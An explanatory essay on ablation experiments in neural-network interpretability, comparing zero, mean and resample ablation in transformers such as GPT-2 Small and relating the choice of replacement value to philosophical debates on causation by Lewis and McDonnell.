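# Complete Removal or Nearest-Alternative Replacement in Ablation Experiments

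## What an ablation experiment is, and why something must be put in the component's place

In an ablation experiment, researchers disable one internal part of a neural network and attribute any change in the network's behaviour to that part. The word comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these experiments to find which of a model's many thousands of parts matter for a given task, such as recalling a fact or making a verb agree with its subject. If the model fails at the task when a part is disabled, that part presumably contributed to performing it.

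An experimenter can't take out part of a neural network and leave a gap, as a surgeon can with tissue. The network is a fixed sequence of calculations, each of which needs a value for every input, so the experimenter has to put some value in place of the part's output. The choice of value affects the result and sometimes reverses the conclusion. Under one of two competing standards, the value should remove the part's contribution completely; under the other, it should be the value the part would have had in the closest relevant alternative case.

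### How a transformer computes

Most current work of this kind is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards and remains a favourite test subject. It first assigns each token in the input a vector of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that all the later parts read from and add to. Twelve layers follow, and each makes two additions. The first comes from twelve attention heads. A head gives each token up to and including the current one a weight, mixes information from those positions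 according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It has 3,072 units, and each unit computes one number from the stream and adds that number times a fixed vector of its own. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the whole update of a layer in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

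new x = x + Attention(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(h))

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer, h is the stream after the attention heads have added their output, and LN is a normalisation that rescales a vector before the next part uses it. After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Since every part only adds to the stream, Oskin can split a token's logit into one contribution per part, plus a remainder that comes directly from the input vectors.

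A component is any internal part that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or an entire layer. It may also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that these weights are not part of the original network, so someone has to find them first. An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given input. It varies with the input and, in a transformer, with the position in the text.

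### Overwriting an activation and measuring the effect

The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and, when the calculation reaches the chosen component, uses a few lines of code to replace its activation with another value. This leaves the earlier part of the run unchanged, while the rest of the run continues from the altered stream. The model's weights do not change, so the next run is normal. If the new value comes from a different prompt, the experimenter runs that prompt first and saves the activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this step by step. The experimenter then repeats the procedure for each component of interest.

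The ablation effect is performance with the component replaced minus performance without intervention. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines it this way and measures performance by loss, so a positive effect means damage. With a score for which higher is better, damage gives a negative effect. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a reader comparing papers has to check both the order and the metric to interpret the sign.

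A common metric is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. For a prompt that begins "The manager", it could be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". A difference of d makes the correct token e^d times as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable and a difference of 4 about 55 times. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the experimenter can ignore components that merely favour verbs. The metric also suits transformers because their components' outputs are added together. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Both *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language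 Models* (2024) and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommend the logit difference, the latter partly because this metric can detect components that push against the correct answer.

In an ablation experiment, the logit difference can make damage to the model look like an improvement. If the wrong answer has the higher logit, a replacement that damages the model indiscriminately tends to pull the two logits together, which raises the difference.

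### Why no value means "off"

Zero seems the obvious value to put in a component's place, because components add their outputs to a running sum and zero adds nothing. Deleting the component has the same effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) considers deleting a component from the network and notes that the net effect is to set its output to 0. Later parts of the network receive only the sum, with no separate signal that a component is missing, and respond to it as they would to any other vector. Removal is therefore also a replacement, although *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes ablation from activation patching, the practice of copying in a value from elsewhere, on the grounds that patching simulates a replacement while ablation "physically removes the component entirely".

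The effect of that vector depends on how training has fitted the later parts to the earlier ones. If a component's output stays close to some large value on every input, later parts will have adjusted to that value, much as a cook sets a kitchen scale to zero with the bowl already on it. When the bowl is lifted off, the scale shows a negative weight. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary because later components might rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. They also found that zeroing gave noisy results in practice, and thought this might be the reason.

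Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, allows one exception, for units whose default value is 0. His example is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. Such a feature is normally zero when the input contains nothing it responds to, whereas zero may not be the default for an ordinary neuron or attention head.

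Researchers still use zeroing, and it does not always ruin the model's output. Oskin zeroed all but eight of the MLP units and attention channels at a position in a model he had trained and let those eight recompute, and the model still produced the same token. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models (models that score the answers of other models), offers zeroing as a measure of the "component-removal effect" when no contrasting input is available. Its documentation warns that zeroing by construction puts the model outside its ordinary range of internal states.

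### Two standards for absence

Philosophers of causation met the same difficulty when they asked what it means for a cause not to occur, and two answers also apply to networks. Under the excision standard, a cause is absent only when nothing of it, and nothing close to it, remains. For a component, this means that the replacement may not carry any trace of the information the component would have held about the current input. In Li and Janson's wording, the value must be "devoid of information about the input". Such an experiment tests whether anything in the activation mattered, but it can't identify which thing. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and note that the activations may encode, among other things, that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. If removing an activation makes the answer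 worse, the loss of any of these may be the reason.

Under the change standard, a cause is absent once its nearest alternative replaces it. Experimenters apply this standard with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant respect and call for different outputs. Mueller uses "The manager", which calls for "is", and "The managers", which calls for "are". The experimenter runs the plural prompt, saves the component's activation, and writes it into a run on the singular prompt. The component now encodes a plural subject, and the rest of what it encodes should stay much the same. This isolates grammatical number but hides anything the two prompts have in common. Someone must also construct the second prompt, which is easy for a singular noun and much harder for a tactful reply.

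### A toy model of verb agreement

A small invented example makes the stakes concrete. A component outputs a single number, a = 6 when the subject of the sentence is singular and a = 4 when it is plural. The model's score for "is" over "are", which one can think of as a logit difference, is

y = 3(a − 5) + s

where s stands for what the rest of the network contributes from its own evidence about the subject: +1 for singular, −1 for plural. The 5 is the level around which later parts read this component. Values above it count towards "is", values below it towards "are". On a singular prompt y = 3(6 − 5) + 1 = 4. On a plural prompt y = −4, which is a score of 4 in favour of "are", the correct answer. So the model gets both prompts right by the same margin.

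Now replace a. The table gives the score in favour of whichever verb is correct, with the ablation effect beside it.

| Value written in | Singular: score for "is" | Effect | Plural: score for "are" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (6 or 4) | 4 | | 4 | |
| 0 | −14 | −18 | 16 | +12 |
| 5, the mean of the two | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| The twin's value (4 or 6) | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| A barely different value (5.9 or 4.1) | 3.7 | −0.3 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

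On the singular prompt, an experimenter who replaces the component's value of 6 with 0 will call the component vital. One who writes in 5 will call it moderately helpful, since the model still prefers "is", and one who writes in 5.9 will call it negligible. Writing in 4, the value from the plural twin, switches the model's answer to "are". The component is the same in every row. The effect is three times the distance between the old value and the new one, and 0 is three times as far from 6 as any change of subject moves this component.

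In the plural column, zeroing the component raises the correct score from 4 to 16, so someone who tested only plural prompts would conclude that the component interferes with agreement. The score rises because later parts of the model treat low values as a sign of a plural subject, and 0 is lower than any value a plural subject produces, so zeroing strengthens the plural signal instead of removing it.

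Averaging over both kinds of prompt does not fix this problem, although it may appear to. For any constant c, the correct score is 1 + 3(c − 5) on the singular prompt and 1 − 3(c − 5) on the plural one, so the average score is always 1 and the average effect is always −3. Replacing the value with zero therefore has the same average effect as replacing it with the mean, even though the effects differ on every prompt. The number of correct answers still depends on the replacement. The model gets both prompts right with the mean of 5, one with 0, and neither with the twin's value.

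The example also shows a gap in each standard. Neither 0 nor 5 carries any information about the subject, so the excision standard, read as a ban on such information, allows both. Yet on the singular prompt, substituting 0 has six times the effect of substituting 5. Under the change standard, an experimenter who took "nearest" literally could make any effect in this model as small as they liked, for example by replacing 6 with 5.9 instead of 4. The standard therefore depends heavily on the word "relevant", which rules out 5.9 because no subject in the task produces it.

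### Indirect object identification

Experiments on real models need a task that the model can perform and that is simple enough to score. The best-known is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced for GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The rule is to output whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it was positive 99.3% of the time.

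The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to compare prompts on which GPT-2 Small succeeds and fails, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. That is well below 99.3%, but the two figures probably measure different things. The model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still give some third word a higher probability than either. Wang and colleagues report an average probability of only 49% for the right name.

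Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Among these are the name movers, which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Ablating a name mover requires choosing what it should output instead of "Mary". One option is zero, and another is the head's average output over many prompts. As Wang and colleagues observe of averages in general, this would remove the information about which name the head outputs but keep the information that it outputs a name.

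It is also easy to make a minimal pair by changing one word, so that Mary does the giving and "John" becomes the right answer. But Heimersheim and Nanda list several other ways to alter an IOI sentence, including swapping the first two names and replacing every name with a new one. Swapping the first two names changes the position of the right answer but not the answer itself, while a sentence with three unrelated names has no single right answer.

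## What it means for a cause not to occur: excision and change

Each of these altered sentences gives "without this information" a different meaning. Philosophers have argued over the general problem for half a century, because the most influential modern account of causation defines a cause by what would have happened without it.

### Lewis's test

In 1748 David Hume wrote of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He offered this as another way of putting his view that causes and effects follow one another regularly, and did not develop it. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), argued that it was a different idea and built a theory on it. He confined himself to particular events, such as battles, conversations and kisses, and asked only whether one event is among the causes of another, leaving aside which of them deserves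 to be called "the" cause. For two distinct events c and e that both happened, e depends causally on c if and only if

if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred.

In symbols, this is ¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e), where O means "occurs", ¬ means "not", and □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …".

To decide whether such a sentence is true, Lewis ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, by their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true when A is impossible.) Roughly, one makes A true while departing as little as possible from the actual world, then checks whether C holds.

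In 1973 Lewis did not say how to weigh one kind of similarity against another, and he accepted that this would make causation vague too. He later proposed a ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) summarises. A world is closer the more of its history matches ours exactly and the less it violates our laws of nature, and a world with a small, local violation can be closer than one without it if the violation allows a long stretch of exact match. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. In the closest world where she doesn't crack it, everything goes as it actually did until just before eight, when a tiny "miracle" stops her. The ordinary laws apply from then on, and no egg reaches the pan. We do not change earlier events to give her a reason to want toast instead.

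Critics of the ranking include Adam Elga, who argued that a world can differ from ours until a few minutes after eight and match it perfectly from then on, with an equally small miracle. Still, the procedure resembles an ablation run, with the overwritten activation replacing the miracle.

The test defines only dependence. Lewis defines causation through chains of dependence, so c causes e if some event d depends on c and e depends on d, or if a longer chain connects them. This makes causation transitive by definition. A cause of a cause of e is also a cause of e, even if e would have happened without that earlier cause.

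### Slightly less hemlock

Without the rule about closeness, the test would give absurd results. Neil McDonnell uses two examples in *The Non-occurrence of Events*. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but if he had thrown himself off a cliff instead, he would have died anyway. In the other example, Michael Jackson died on 25 June 2009, the same day Cristiano Ronaldo signed for Real Madrid. If Jackson had spent the day sabotaging the deal instead of taking pain medication, he might have lived and Ronaldo would not have signed, which would make the death a cause of the transfer. Neither alternative is anywhere near the closest, so the rule excludes both.

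The rule also favours alternatives that are too close. A world in which Socrates drinks slightly less hemlock is closer to ours than a world in which he drinks none. Suppose the smaller dose makes it a different act of drinking. Then the actual drinking does not occur in that world, but Socrates still dies, so by Lewis's test the drinking was not a cause of his death.

Whether a few drops more or less make it a different event depends on how fragile the event is. Philosophers call an event fragile if it could not have happened at a slightly different time or in a slightly different manner. Lewis gave an easy case in a footnote. If Socrates had fled and been eaten by a lion, we could still call that event "the death of Socrates", but it would not have been the death he actually died. Lewis returned to the question in his 1999 lectures, *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004), where he asked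 how much delay or change it takes to replace one event with another and concluded that there was no determinate answer. He had recently moved a seminar talk from October to December, which must have changed the discussion a good deal, but he moved it instead of cancelling it because he wanted "that very event" to take place.

Counting events as robust wouldn't solve the problem. The closest world without the drinking would then be one in which he drinks a dose just small enough to count as a different event, and that dose might also kill him.

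Lewis, who credits the difficulty to Jonathan Bennett, thinks that people asked to suppose an event did not happen imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history, leaving behind no fragment or approximation of itself", rather than looking for the closest world. If Socrates drinks neither hemlock nor anything like it, he survives that day, so the drinking counts as a cause after all. The excision standard comes from this idea. Lewis mentions it as one possible repair to his analysis but adopts another.

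### Varying the cause instead of removing it

The other remedy is to stop looking for a single alternative. Lewis introduces the term "alteration" for a version of an event specified down to its exact time and manner, and he declines to say which alterations are the same event and which are merely similar ones. An event c influences an event e if there is a substantial range of different, not-too-distant alterations of c (call them c₁, c₂ and so on) and a range of alterations of e, at least some of which differ, such that

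if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred; if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred; and so on.

He pictures someone who comes upon a complicated machine and wiggles one part after another to see what else wiggles. The alterations may include complete absence but need not, and they are not limited to the closest ones. Causation is again a chain, but each step is now one of influence.

A slightly smaller dose of hemlock might kill Socrates a few minutes later, and a much smaller one might not kill him at all. On this view, it doesn't matter which of these doses would count as "not drinking the hemlock". Similarly, in the toy model of verb agreement, the effect is always three times the distance between the old value and the new one. Reporting that pattern describes what the component does without deciding which row of the table represents its absence.

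But it takes little for one event to influence another. A victim who takes poison on a full stomach may die more slowly, so the time and manner of the death depend on the dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, from Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Lewis says we may neglect very small influences, such as the gravity of a distant planet acting on a thrown rock, just as we call a box empty despite a little dust. But a month's delay is not negligible, and he accepts that events which delay an effect are among its causes.

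Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, Influence, and Effluence*, rejects the theory altogether, holding that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one of his cases, Pam presses a button and Vic is electrocuted. Schaffer takes it as obvious that Pam caused this, since a detective could cite her action to explain it and a judge would certainly blame her. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, points out that this objection and a later one by Ned Hall have much the same structure as a kind of case that Lewis had explicitly claimed to handle, and asks whether the objections are valid.

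Lewis gives no measure of distance for "not-too-distant", and hopes that his definition is vague in the same places as the everyday concept. So someone still has to judge which alternatives are relevant, although the judgement now concerns a range instead of a single case.

### Suzy's ball and the four pairings

McDonnell returns to the repair that Lewis passed over, and complains that nobody has explained what complete excision is. He asks what someone who accepts the simple version of the counterfactual analysis of causation, with its single "if c had not occurred", should mean by those words. He does not defend the analysis itself, and says that readers who reject it for other reasons will find nothing to change their minds.

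He begins by taking both standards at their most extreme, so that excision leaves no part or aspect of the event and any difference at all counts as a change. In his example, Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. If one excises the throw, there is no ball in the air and the bottle survives. If one merely changes the throw, Suzy might throw a heavy green ball instead, and the bottle still breaks.

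Lewis's test involves the non-occurrence of both the cause and the effect. Either of the two standards for non-occurrence can apply to each, so the test has four versions. Everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, so any version that implies otherwise must be wrong.

| Standard for the cause | Standard for the effect | Condition for c to cause e | Result for Suzy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|
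| Excision | Excision | Altering c completely alters e completely | Not a cause: the glass, for one thing, keeps its colour |
| Change | Change | Altering c in any way alters e in some way | Not a cause: a green ball breaks the bottle in the same way |
| Change | Excision | Altering c in any way alters e completely | Not a cause: a green ball alters nothing |
| Excision | Change | Altering c completely alters e in some way | A cause: without the throw, the bottle stays whole |

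Only the last version gives the right answer. McDonnell concludes that the simple analysis needs a double standard, in which we excise the cause completely and ask whether the effect changes.

The example proves less than it seems to, because the version that passes is the weakest of the four. Anything that satisfies one of the other conditions also satisfies this one. If every change to the throw alters the breaking, then so does removing the throw, and if removing the throw alters the breaking completely, then removing it has some effect on the breaking. A case of genuine causation can show that a test is too strict, but showing that a test is too lenient requires events that are not causes.

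The green ball example also depends on the pretence that the ball's colour has no effect on the bottle, as McDonnell acknowledges in a note. In reality, a different colour means slightly different matter on the ball's surface, with a slightly different mass and charge, which would affect the bottle minutely. Under the rough definitions any effect is enough, so with real physics the version that applies the change standard on both sides would also pass.

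### Too many causes, and the void

In real physics, all matter exerts some gravity, so removing any earlier event whose influence could have reached the bottle would change the breaking slightly. The double standard therefore counts all such events as causes of the breaking, including ones that are not. Lewis once considered a theory that would make a dog's barking several streets away a cause of the bottle's breaking, and thought this was enough to refute it. McDonnell calls this the problem of too many causes and admits that his own first version suffers from it.

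He solves it by distinguishing an event's essential features from its accidental ones. The essential features are simply those that characterise the event in a given context. When people ask why the bottle broke, they care that it smashed, not about the shape of its base. On this account, an effect fails to occur when it lacks at least one essential feature. The dog's bark may shift the path of a fragment, but the bottle smashes with or without it, so the bark is not a cause. Similarly, a distant star pulls slightly on a bullet but makes no difference to whether the bullet strikes a senator.

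The cause raises a similar problem. L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, in a passage that McDonnell quotes, asked whether excision requires "some sort of metaphysical scalpel" and what it leaves behind: "The Void?" On the rough definition it does leave a void, since no part or aspect of the event may remain. If Suzy, her ball and the air around them vanished and left nothing in their place, the disturbance would reach everything nearby. Any ordinary event would then count as a cause of everything around it, however unrelated.

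Essential features solve this problem too. To excise an event, one removes all of its essential features and leaves the rest alone. If the essential feature is the throwing of the ball, the closest world without it still contains Suzy, in her usual clothes, doing whatever departs least from what actually happened, perhaps holding on to the ball. Paul and Hall then turn to a different approach, which distinguishes a system's default state from deviations from it. McDonnell sets that approach aside as a rival. Mueller's argument that zero can be a suitable replacement for units whose default value is zero is closer to Paul and Hall's approach than to excision.

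The two repairs lead to a more exact version of the test. Say that an event wholly occurs when all its essential features are present, and partially occurs when at least some of them are. Writing P for "at least partially occurs", the revised condition is

¬P(c) □→ ¬O(e)

or, in words: if c had not even partially occurred, e would not have wholly occurred. Between the worlds where c wholly occurs and those where it is completely gone lies a gap, made up of worlds that contain some of its essential features and lack others. When one asks about the cause, these worlds don't count as cases of its absence. When one asks about the effect, they do.

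McDonnell considers where else the asymmetry might come from. It can't come from the events themselves, because the same event may be an effect of one thing and a cause of another. Lewis's ranking of worlds doesn't produce it either, because the ranking counts departures from what actually happened, and replacing c with something similar is a smaller departure than removing it. An unchanged antecedent would yield excision only under a different ranking, in which context somehow made the worlds without any trace of c the closest.

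The distinction between excision and change is also separate from the distinction between robust and fragile events. Fragility determines how much an event could have differed and still been the same event, but leaves open what to imagine in its place. Even if a bottle's smashing is very fragile, one can imagine either that the bottle smashed a moment later or that it never smashed.

### Does the argument survive its own repair?

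Once only essential features count, the Suzy case no longer rules out the versions that treat cause and effect alike. Suppose the effect's only essential feature is that the bottle smashes. Then losing one essential feature is the same as losing all of them, and it does not matter that the glass keeps its colour. Excising the throw removes the smashing, so the version that uses excision for both cause and effect now gives the right answer.

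The same happens with the cause if its only essential feature is the throwing of the ball. All four versions then agree that the throw was a cause. McDonnell grants that the standards coincide whenever an event has just one essential feature, and gives this as one reason philosophers took so long to notice the difference. He also grants that they can agree when an event has several. If it is essential that Suzy is involved, that a ball is involved and that there is a throw, the change standard requires only one of these to be missing. The closest such world is plausibly one in which Suzy drops the ball, since that is a smaller change than turning her into someone else, and the bottle survives there too.

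The change standard fails only if the cause has an essential feature that is easy to alter and makes no difference to the effect. For example, if it is essential that the ball was red, the nearest alternative is a ball of another colour, and the bottle still breaks. But it is hard to see why someone who wants to know what broke the bottle would treat the ball's colour as essential, except that the example mentions it.

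Socrates drinking hemlock is a better example. If the particular poison is treated as essential to the event, the nearest alternative may be that he drinks another, equally deadly poison. The change standard then implies that drinking hemlock did not kill Socrates, which most people find absurd. McDonnell relies on everyday claims of this sort, and rejects the view that a genuine cause can contain no more detail than its effect required. These claims support excising the cause, but only because they describe it in more detail than necessary. Someone who described every cause with only the necessary detail could use either standard.

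The result therefore depends on which features of an event count as essential. McDonnell answers that context decides this, but says he will not try to explain how context selects the features or what qualifies. Without that explanation, a bad list of features can bring back the problem he set out to solve. On his account, if Suzy's involvement is essential to an event, excising that event requires that there be no Suzy. Suppose that she whistles as she throws the ball, and that the essential features of the whistling are Suzy and the whistle. Excising both means that nobody throws the ball and the bottle stays whole, so her whistling counts as a cause of the bottle's breaking. One can avoid this result by declaring that Suzy is not an essential feature of her own whistling in this context, but the definition of excision gives no basis for doing so, and the person applying the test has to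 know already that whistling does not break bottles.

Under the change standard, the whistle does not count as a cause, because in the nearest alternative Suzy throws the ball in silence and the bottle still breaks. Excision thus tends to count too many things as causes when removing an event also removes something else that affects the outcome. Change tends to count too few when a nearby alternative would have had the same effect. An experimenter who wipes out an activation risks the first error, since the activation may carry several things that affect the output, as with the Colosseum prompt.

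McDonnell also argues that abandoning Lewis's theory doesn't avoid the choice, because someone must still select the relevant alternatives in contrastive theories, which compare a cause with a stated alternative, and in interventionist theories, which vary a quantity in a causal model.

### The purple flame

The double standard affects chains of causes. In a case adapted from Douglas Ehring, someone throws potassium salts into a fire and the flame turns purple. The purple flame sets the curtains alight. It seems right that the salts caused the purple flame and that the purple flame caused the curtains to burn. Yet nobody would say that the salts caused the curtains to burn, since an ordinary yellow flame would also have set them alight.

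Suppose that being purple and being a flame are both essential features of the purple flame. Without the salts there would still have been a flame, but not a purple one, so the event would not have wholly occurred, and this is enough to make the salts a cause of it. Treating the purple flame as a cause in turn means removing both features, and the curtains would not have burned without a flame. Each step passes the revised test, although the salts affected only the colour and the curtains' burning depended only on the flame. McDonnell sees it as an advantage of his account that its structure lets one predict such failures of transitivity, which arise whenever the feature that the first event affects is not the one that matters for the last.

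This case is also better evidence for the double standard than Suzy's ball, at least for the effect. If the effect had to be excised, the salts would not count as a cause of the purple flame, because removing them still leaves a flame.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul takes causes and effects to be aspects of events. On this view, the salts caused the flame's being purple, while the flame's touching the flammable material caused the fire to spread. These two causal relations don't form a chain, so causation may still be transitive. The double standard is also unnecessary, since each aspect is a single feature. Lewis allows for this approach too, and suggests that naming an aspect is best understood as limiting the range of relevant alterations.

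Lewis defends transitivity even when the result sounds odd, provided the middle event is the same in both steps. In one example, a dog bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger, so he sets off a bomb with his left hand. Lewis holds that the bite was a cause of the explosion, though he admits to some ambivalence. He thinks people resist this conclusion partly because bites do not generally lead to explosions and because the bomb would have gone off anyway. McDonnell can deny that the bite was a cause, since it affected which hand the man used and the explosion depended on his using one hand or the other. He acknowledges that giving up transitivity is a drawback, because Lewis's original theory needed it to handle some cases in which a backup is ready to produce the effect.

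Whichever description one prefers, two causal links form a chain only if they concern the same feature of what connects them. This also applies to a network. Suppose an experimenter disables an early component and the output of a later attention head changes, then disables that head and the model no longer gives the right name. This does not show that the early component helped to produce the name, because it may have changed a feature of the head's output that the answer did not depend on, as the salts changed the colour of the flame.

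## Complete removal: replacements that carry no information about the input

An experimenter who wants to remove a component completely has to decide what counts as its contribution. That could be everything the component writes into the residual stream, or only the part of its output that changes with the input, since the rest is the same for every input.

### A constant part and a part that varies

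Choose a set of prompts D, such as all the IOI prompts, and let μ be the component's average activation over D. Its activation on a prompt x is then

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where δ(x), the deviation, is what remains after subtracting the average. The mean μ is the same for every prompt, so it can't reveal which prompt the model is reading. Everything in the component's output that distinguishes x from the other prompts in D is in δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation, which writes in μ, removes only the deviation.

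In the toy model of verb agreement, the mean μ is 5, and the deviation is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. Zeroing the component on a singular prompt lowers the score for "is" by 18. Removing the mean accounts for 15 of this and removing the deviation for 3, so most of the drop does not depend on whether the subject is singular or plural.

In a network, removing the mean μ comes closest to leaving the void that Paul and Hall asked about, because μ was present on every input. McDonnell's rule of removing only the essential features favours mean ablation if the question is how the model distinguishes singular from plural subjects.

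Which facts count as constant depends on D. On IOI prompts, the fact that a name mover writes some name is part of μ. If D also contains ordinary text, the head writes a name on only some prompts, so that fact is part of δ(x) instead. A replacement "without information about the input" therefore doesn't distinguish the input from the others in D, though it may still carry a good deal of information about what they all have in common.

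### Zero ablation

Zeroing a component requires no dataset and removes its entire output, including any part that is constant across inputs. This suits someone who wants to rebuild a behaviour from a few components, because anything the discarded components supplied would then have to come from elsewhere.

Zero ablation can be too severe for other purposes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zero and mean ablation for cutting a model down to the components needed for one task. The reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Some of the extra components may only restore averages that zeroing removed. If so, the circuit includes components that don't process the information in the prompt.

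Zero would be a fair signal of absence if the model had been trained to treat it as one. Dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, partly does this, since the model learns to predict well with parts missing. Li and Janson expect zeroing to measure the loss of information accurately in such a model. But retraining a model with dropout produces a different model. Dropout also encourages the model to spread each job over many components so that it can do without any one of them, which makes it harder to say what each component does.

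A zero ablation experiment may leave some activations unchanged. Li and Janson did not zero any activations at the first position, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. Attention heads may attend to this position when nothing in the text gives a strong signal. Li and Janson treated it as part of the architecture because it can't distinguish one prompt from another.

### Mean ablation

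The usual justification for the mean is statistical. Of all constants, μ has the smallest expected squared distance from the actual activation, so by that measure it is the best single guess. If the network's output also depends linearly on the activation, so that

output = M(x)·a + b(x)

and M(x) is statistically independent of the component's activation, then the mean is also the constant that keeps the output closest to the original in squared distance. Li and Janson point out that most networks are far from linear in this sense, and that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor guess.

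Suppose a component encodes the month mentioned in a sentence as one of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle around zero. If all months are equally common, the mean is the centre of the circle, an activation that no month produces. Zero and mean ablation are the same here, so switching from one to the other doesn't help.

The model's output at the centre depends on its later parts. If they score each month by how far the point lies in that month's direction, all twelve months get the same score, which is sensible when the input to those parts carries no information about the month. But if they first rescale the point to a standard length, the centre has no direction to preserve, and a tiny disturbance determines which month the model outputs. Both designs work equally well on every real input, so training doesn't favour the one that gives equal scores at the centre.

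A mean can also accidentally carry information about the input. Experimenters often average separately at each position in the prompt, and IOI prompts differ in length. The last position of the longest prompt may have only one activation to average, so the "mean" is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all the positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

### Resample ablation and the case for it

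Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with a(x′), its activation on another prompt x′ drawn at random from D. This equals μ + δ(x′), so the constant part stays and the deviation for x′ replaces the original one. The component produces this value on an actual input, so in the months example it is always a point on the circle, though usually the wrong one.

The main argument for resampling comes from causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing explanations of a network's behaviour. Such an explanation implies that certain activations are irrelevant, or relevant only in some respect. If an activation is irrelevant, replacing it with its value on another randomly chosen input should not change the model's average performance, so any change counts against the explanation.

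A constant is a less reliable test of irrelevance. It may be a value that the component never takes, like the centre of the circle, and the model's response to it may push the output in a consistent direction. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and holding an irrelevant component at its mean happens to raise the estimates. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on houses that the model already overprices, because the errors grow, and harmful on houses that it underprices, because the errors shrink.

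Replacing a component's output with a constant also removes all its variation, and other parts of the model may respond to that. For example, a model trained with dropout might normally use one component and use a substitute only when the first outputs zero. Zeroing the first component then barely reduces performance, so the component appears unused. Resampling its output instead supplies a wrong but normal-looking value, so the substitute stays inactive and performance falls.

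This example supports resampling only as a test of whether a component matters. It is hard to tell from the result how much the component contributes, because the model has lost true information and is also using false information. When the activation comes from a randomly drawn prompt, the model names the wrong month with full confidence in eleven runs out of twelve, whereas a model that only lacked the information would spread its probability over all twelve months.

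When resampling several activations that are irrelevant according to an explanation, the experimenter can take all the replacements from the same other prompt or each from a different one. Using different prompts tests a stronger claim, because it also destroys any agreement that normally exists among those activations.

The make-up of D also has a large effect. Greater-Than, another task for GPT-2 Small, has prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a number above 12. Li and Janson's prompts for this task all follow one template and differ only in the noun and the years. Their IOI prompts follow several templates, and one may have "bone" where another has "argument". Resampling on IOI therefore inserts information about the wrong words throughout the sentence, as well as the wrong names. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively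 little damage on Greater-Than and a lot on IOI.

### Default states and features that are usually off

Mueller's exception for sparse autoencoders rests on how these networks represent an activation. They approximate it as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current input. Setting f₁ to zero removes the first feature's term and leaves the others. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, describes an autoencoder trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, in which 100 of 16,384 features are active on any one token. The average feature is therefore off more than 99% of the time.

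For such a feature, zero is by far the most common value and is also close to the mean. A feature with a strength of 10 on 0.6% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.06, so zero and mean ablation are practically the same.

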